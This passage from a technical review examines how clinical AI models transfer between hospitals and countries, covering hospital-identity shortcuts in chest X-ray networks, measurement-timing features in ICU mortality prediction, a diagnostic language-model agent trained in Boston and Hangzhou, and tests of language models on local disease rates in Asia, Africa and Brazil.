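As with Taipei and Boston, the combined score includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals, which here raise it well above either hospital's own score. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, compared with one in five of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the images and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861.

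The network could easily have learned such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained a similar network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient revealed the hospital in some images, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify it, probably because equipment and image processing differed between hospitals.

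Training at only one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward scans showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency scans. A model could therefore use the type of machine as a clue to pneumonia.

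To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers built five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals combined | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
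| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is clear evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. The fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% interval there for the network trained on equal rates ran from 0.645 to 0.819, which overlaps the intervals for all the other networks.

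The study also does not show that pooling was harmful overall. With all the available images, the pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than a network trained at NIH (0.725) or one trained at Mount Sinai (0.756), though the intervals for these scores overlap too. The benefit of more varied images may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

The later intensive-care studies suggest that the problem depends on how much disease rates differ. In the four databases that Rockenschaub and colleagues pooled, death rates ranged from 5.5% to 15.8%, and ranking patients only by database would give an AUROC of 0.57. The death rates in Taipei and Boston were even closer. Differences this small can distort a combined score slightly, but much less than in the pneumonia study.

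Anchor regression would not prevent this shortcut and could encourage it. Its penalty falls when the average prediction for each database matches the actual rate there, and a model can achieve this by recognising the database. External validation, as in most of Londschien and colleagues' tests, shows whether the trained model works elsewhere. Equalising disease rates between the training hospitals, as in the balanced X-ray group, removes the incentive to use this shortcut but means discarding cases.

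### When staff take measurements

The timing of tests in a patient's record can also reveal local practice. At one hospital, nurses may check blood pressure more often when they are worried, so frequent readings can predict death even if the readings are normal. At another hospital, frequent readings may be routine.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, October 2026) measured how well this information transfers. Pike predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using three increasingly detailed sets of inputs. The simplest consisted mainly of each patient's latest measurements. The next added how the measurements had changed, including trends and extreme values. The most detailed also included when and how often staff took each measurement.

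Pike trained models on 7,762 Boston patients from MIMIC-III and tested them on later patients from the same hospital and on patients from 204 eICU hospitals.

| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| With changes over time | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| With measurement patterns too | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Changes over time helped in both places, but measurement patterns helped only in Boston. When Pike gave each eICU hospital equal weight, the patterns made predictions slightly worse. They helped in 48% of the hospitals, about what one would expect by chance.

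Pike then trained models on eICU patients. The next table shows how adding measurement patterns changed the log loss (binary cross-entropy). A negative number is an improvement.

| Training patients | Test patients | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 7,762 | Later Boston | −0.0056 |
| Boston, 7,762 | eICU | +0.0011 |
| eICU, full group | Boston, MIMIC-III | −0.0054 |
| eICU, full group | Later Boston | −0.0038 |
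| eICU, 7,762 | Boston, MIMIC-III | −0.0084 |
| eICU, 7,762 | Later Boston | −0.0020 |

The benefit from eICU training carried over to Boston, even when Pike limited the training data to the size of the original Boston group. Adding the later Boston patients to the Boston training data produced no clear benefit in eICU. The number of hospitals therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients. A model trained on many different routines may learn which measurement patterns indicate a worried nurse in most hospitals. Pike notes that the two databases also differ in their patients and definitions, so the comparison does not prove that the variety of hospitals was the cause.

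Using measurement patterns also makes a model more fragile. When Pike randomly removed three-quarters of the measurements from eICU records, models that used the patterns did worse than models that did not, even though both had trained on eICU. Retraining on similarly thinned records restored the advantage of using the patterns but made predictions on complete records worse. Such a model's predictions could therefore get worse if a hospital changed how often its nurses record vital signs, even if its patients stayed the same.

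A single large health system may supply enough variety for some purposes. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 127,332 intensive-care patients from Mass General Brigham to estimate risks from simulated futures. Without retraining, the model matched a conventional model from the same health system on MIMIC-IV and beat it on eICU. The eICU patients came only from 133 hospitals with fairly complete records of heart rate and medication, so the test is weaker evidence about hospitals that record little.

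Hospitals that cannot pool their records can use federated training, in which each hospital trains the model on its own patients and shares only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a test with 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations from two Chicago health systems and the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. Across 12 prediction tasks, federated training kept most of the performance of training on pooled records. Hospitals would first have to agree on common definitions and formats, as the three institutions in this test did.

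## Diagnostic language models trained in Boston and Hangzhou

A diagnostic model ranks diseases for one patient, whereas most of the models described so far rank patients by their risk of one outcome. The frequency of each disease can therefore directly change a diagnostic model's answer. In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that questions patients and lists likely diagnoses. They trained one version on records from Boston and another on records from Hangzhou, in eastern China, then tested each on the other city's patients. The Boston version matched or beat a general-purpose language model in Hangzhou, but the Hangzhou version did worse than a general-purpose model in Boston.

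### How the agent questions a patient

Qwen 2.5, a large language model (the type of program behind chatbots), handles the conversation. The researchers left Qwen unchanged and added two small neural networks, which they trained on hospital records. One network picks the next question, and the other estimates the probability of each disease.

The team drew up a checklist of 1,262 symptoms and details from Chinese medical textbooks, with 1,398 questions about them. A language model read each hospital record and marked every item as confirmed, denied or not mentioned. The marked records served as practice patients for the question network. The network received a reward for each symptom it confirmed or ruled out, and a further reward when an answer changed the estimated disease probabilities. Each question also brought a small penalty, so the network learned to ask the questions that were most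 informative about that hospital's patients.

The disease network was trained on the same checklists and on each patient's medical history. Its loss for a patient is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the diagnosis listed first in the record. Without any information about a patient, the network would minimize its average loss by matching its probabilities to each disease's share of the training records. It therefore starts from the hospital's disease frequencies, and the patient's answers raise or lower the probabilities.

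In the tests, another language model played the patient and answered from a real patient record. In one example, the patient was a 67-year-old woman with worsening breathlessness. The agent asked about her medical history, swelling, chest pain and cough, and when she became breathless. After ten questions, it ranked heart failure first and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, second.

### Results of the exchange

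For the exchange, Sun and colleagues used a subset of 264,178 Hangzhou records, from patients who had been in intensive care, had surgery or needed resuscitation. They retrained the Hangzhou agent on this subset. Each test used 2,500 patients.

| Test patients | Model | Correct first guess | Correct within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, all types | Agent trained on all types in Hangzhou | 49% | 81% |
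| | Qwen 2.5 alone | 34% | 56% |
| Hangzhou, subset | Agent trained in Boston | 38% | 63% |
| | Qwen 2.5 alone | 37% | 56% |
| Boston | Agent trained in Boston | 31% | 56% |
| | Agent trained on Hangzhou subset | 18% | 38% |
| | Llama 3.3 alone | 23% | 44% |
| | Qwen 2.5 alone | 23% | 40% |

The margin of error on a difference between two models is at most about 3 percentage points. In Hangzhou, the Boston agent's first guesses were therefore not measurably better than Qwen's, but its lists of five guesses were.

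In Boston, the Hangzhou agent did worse on both measures than Llama 3.3, the best general model there. Qwen is a fairer comparison because it is the language model inside the agent. The agent scored 5 points lower than Qwen on first guesses and 2 points lower on top five guesses, though the 2-point gap could be chance. Training in Hangzhou made first guesses in Boston worse and gave no clear benefit.

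Qwen also did much worse in Boston than in Hangzhou, so the Boston diagnoses were harder to predict even without hospital training. That helps explain why 18% is so far below 38%, but not why training helped in one direction and did harm in the other.

### Possible causes of the asymmetry

The amount of data is an unlikely cause, since the Boston dataset had 260,370 usable records, almost the same number as the Hangzhou subset.

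Disease mix is a more likely explanation. Circulatory and digestive diseases made up nearly half of the Boston admissions, and eye and ear diseases hardly appeared. The full Hangzhou dataset, which includes outpatients from every department, was more balanced.

Sun and colleagues chose the subset to resemble the Boston data, which they describe as coming only from intensive care. That cannot be right, because they started with 384,519 Boston admissions from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and the published descriptions of those databases list only about 127,000 adult intensive-care stays in total. Most of the Boston records must come from ordinary wards, so the Hangzhou agent may have learned from a narrower, more surgical group of patients than the Boston agent did. This difference could account for much of the asymmetry.

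Such differences in prevalence can change which disease ranks first, even though they leave AUROC unchanged. Suppose a patient's findings are twice as common in pneumonia as in heart failure. At a hospital where heart failure accounts for 12% of admissions and pneumonia for 3%, heart failure is still twice as likely as pneumonia (12 × 1 against 3 × 2). At a hospital where heart failure accounts for 3% and pneumonia for 6%, pneumonia is four times as likely (6 × 2 against 3 × 1).

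Most of the agent's advantage on Hangzhou patients came from this ranking rather than from better questions. When Qwen was given the agent's conversations with those patients, the accuracy of its first guesses rose from 34% to 37%, still far below the agent's 49%. To measure the effect of disease mix, researchers could use the multi-disease log-odds correction to adjust the Hangzhou agent's probabilities to Boston's disease frequencies. If the agent then matched Qwen's accuracy on Boston patients, disease mix would be the main cause of the gap there.

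The Boston records are also more detailed. They averaged 1,048 words, compared with 248 in the full Hangzhou dataset, although word counts in English and Chinese are only roughly comparable. The Hangzhou agent probably learned from patients with few recorded symptoms and was then tested on simulated Boston patients who could report many more.

Language probably mattered less, because the checklist has the same form in both languages and the researchers translated the rest of each patient's history. Both agents also used the same base model, Qwen, so its weaknesses cannot easily explain why one agent transferred better.

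Coding affects what counts as a correct answer, because the researchers used only the first-listed diagnosis, shortened to a three-character code, and hospitals differ in which diagnosis they list first. US coding rules, for example, generally place heart failure in a patient with high blood pressure under hypertensive heart disease, which has a different code. In another test, the researchers gave DeepSeek R1, a step-by-step reasoning model, a short list that always included the recorded diagnosis. After questioning simulated Boston patients, it chose that diagnosis in only 43% of cases. In some of the others, it may have chosen another disease the patient had.

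The number of possible diagnoses matters too. The two datasets together contain 512 diseases, and the agent cannot name a disease that was absent from its training records. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) used MIMIC-IV admissions but only 19 diagnostic classes.

| Model | All information supplied | Model gathers information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, without reasoning | 90.4% | 83.6% |
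| Qwen 3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

In Sun's study, DeepSeek R1 named the recorded diagnosis for 38% of Boston patients, even when given complete records. Newer models are better, but Qwen 3.5 2B scored 82% despite being much smaller, so the shorter list probably explains much of the difference. The results also suggest that poor questioning, the weakness Sun and colleagues set out to fix, is small in at least one current model.

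### How language models learn disease frequencies

A general language model learns its disease probabilities from text. It is trained to predict the next word, with the same −log p loss as the agent's disease network. Suppose 1,000 passages describe a traveller's fever in the same way, and 700 of them go on to name malaria. The loss is lowest when the model gives malaria a probability of 70%, even if malaria causes only 20% of such fevers and doctors seldom write about the ordinary viral infections that cause the rest. Fine-tuning on hospital records moves the model's probabilities towards the hospital's recorded rates, which may also reflect how the hospital codes diagnoses.

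*Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that only counts how often findings and diagnoses appear together in text. The program answered diagnosis questions from medical exams about as accurately as language models trained on the same text. Combining the two approaches improved the results, which suggests that they work differently.

Language models also tend to do worse on rare diseases, but it is hard to tell whether the cause is rarity itself or how little is written about them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested seven models on ultra-rare diseases and somewhat less rare ones. The average score per disease was 0.159 higher for the less rare group. When the researchers compared diseases with similar numbers of published cases in their dataset, the gap was still between 0.15 and 0.17. They do not claim to have separated the two causes, because they could not measure how often each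 disease appeared in the models' training text.

Developers can also rank diseases outside the language model. *MoBayes* (2026) uses a language model for conversation and a separate probability calculation for diagnosis. Across 49 diseases, its performance was nearly the same for common and rare conditions, while a language model alone did much worse on the rare ones. Such a system would let a hospital enter its own disease rates.

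*ProbMedTOD* (2026) gets its disease rates by asking a language model how many people per million have each disease in "the general adult population", without naming a country. For a disease such as hepatitis B, no single rate would be accurate for both Taiwan and the United States.

Models from 2025 estimated such rates poorly even for the United States. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with ten national datasets, including the NHANES health survey. For example, they asked how likely a person of a given age was to have used marijuana. A score of 0 meant answers no better than a naive guess, and 100 meant answers statistically indistinguishable from the real data. The best open-weight model scored 41 when the question gave one characteristic, such as age, and 33 when it gave two to five.

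OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open-weight models on the harder questions, but no model clearly beat 46, the score that giving everyone the national average would have earned. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

### Stating the patient's country

Telling a model where a patient lives could, in principle, help it adjust for local disease rates. *Does Country Matter?* (Munira and Kabir, 2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers selected 156 people from a kidney-disease survey in Bangladesh whom both models had classified correctly, including 65 with chronic kidney disease. They changed only the country in the prompt.

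| Country in the prompt | Cases Qwen3 detected, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan, Spain | 65 |
| Finland | 59 |
| France | 57 |
| Tonga, Mauritius, Maldives | 53–55 |
| Afghanistan | 51 |
| Norway, Iceland | 50 |

These changes did not follow real prevalence. Kidney disease is relatively common in Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, yet Qwen3 detected fewer cases when the prompt named those countries than when it named Finland or France, where the disease is rarer. Mistral barely changed, except that it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 healthy people when the prompt placed them in the United Arab Emirates. Every selected person had initially received a correct answer, so changing the country could only make the results worse. The experiment therefore shows that the answers were unstable, but not whether naming the right country helps.

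Larger models also respond to location. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same description of headache, nausea and blurred vision in six languages, 30 times in each language. The table gives the share of answers that recommended an emergency room.

| Language | No location | "United States" added |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
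| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Gemini rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every language. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the rate from 30% to 7%, and placing the patient in Mumbai cut it to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and follows that country's habits of care. This can only be part of the explanation. If it were all of it, the rates should have been similar when every prompt named the United States, but they ranged from 40% to 97%. The test also covered only one set of symptoms and measured where the model sent the patient, not its diagnosis.

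*Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) tested diagnosis by giving Gemini Ultra, since superseded, 52 invented patients covering 50 diseases. The model was right 47% of the time from symptoms alone and 61.5% of the time with location, risk factors, age and sex added. Changing the patients' location to San Francisco generally lowered accuracy, though by less when the prompt also gave full symptoms and risk factors. Some of that drop is reasonable, since a patient in San Francisco is less likely to have a tropical disease unless something else, such as recent travel, points to one.

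None of these three experiments gave a model an actual disease rate. A direct test would give the model different local prevalences and check whether its odds for the disease changed in proportion to the odds implied by each prevalence, as Bayes' rule requires.

### Tests in South Africa, Brazil and West Africa

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten leading models from late 2025 on the notes, laboratory results and scans of inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases to decide the correct diagnosis. Three language models then scored every answer from 1 to 5.

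| | Diagnostic accuracy (mean) | Answers with a serious safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 3.29 | 11% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (lowest accuracy) | 2.91 | 18% |
| Ward doctors | 2.72 | 22% |

The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage because the researchers chose 161 of the cases for strong disagreement between the models and the ward's diagnoses. But when specialists with more seniority reviewed 20 cases where the models had disagreed most with the original specialists, they tended to agree with the models. Nine of the ten models then scored higher than the original specialists.

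This is good evidence that general models can diagnose patients in an African hospital without local training. It is weaker evidence that they know local disease rates, because Bassett and colleagues excluded patients who lacked an essential test, such as a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia. Doctors rely most on knowing what is common when they diagnose those patients.

Tropical diseases were no harder to diagnose than others in a Brazilian test. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English benchmarks*, collected 2,892 published case reports and prepared each in Portuguese and English. They tested diagnosis on 2,135 of the reports and compared the full collection with 219 tropical cases.

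| Model | Portuguese: all | Portuguese: tropical | English: all | English: tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% | 60.1% | 61.5% | 64.2% |
| Sabiá-4 | 43.4% | 51.3% | 54.1% | 58.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.1% | 44.6% | 52.3% | 60.1% |

Every model did better in English, even Sabiá-4, a model built for Brazilian Portuguese. The patients were the same in both languages, so disease mix cannot explain this gap. Souza and colleagues think the tropical cases were easy because the medical literature covers diseases such as dengue and Chagas disease well. Tuberculosis, which is known worldwide, also made up 71 of the 219 cases. Some of the published reports may have been in the models' training data, though accuracy did not vary with the year of publication. The two best performers, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, so current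 models may do better.

A Nigerian test, *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), is less informative. It uses 200 artificial cases of fever, and for each one a model must choose whether to refer the patient immediately, refer the same day or treat locally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 67.5% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in 43%. Always answering "refer now" would have scored 50%. All six models received a perfect safety score because none recommended local treatment for an emergency, but two of the six almost never gave an answer in the required form. One author set all the correct answers and also develops a product that runs on Claude Sonnet.

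*Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* tested whether open models could tell viral infections from other illnesses at real first visits in West Africa, before any diagnosis. Without further training, the open models were overconfident and did worse than simple statistical models trained on local patients. Showing them records of similar patients helped only a little.

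The Brazilian and West African results are compatible. A published case report often includes a test result that is far more common in one disease than in any other, in which case local disease rates hardly affect the diagnosis. Fever on a first visit fits many infections almost equally well, so the most likely diagnosis depends heavily on which of them are common locally.
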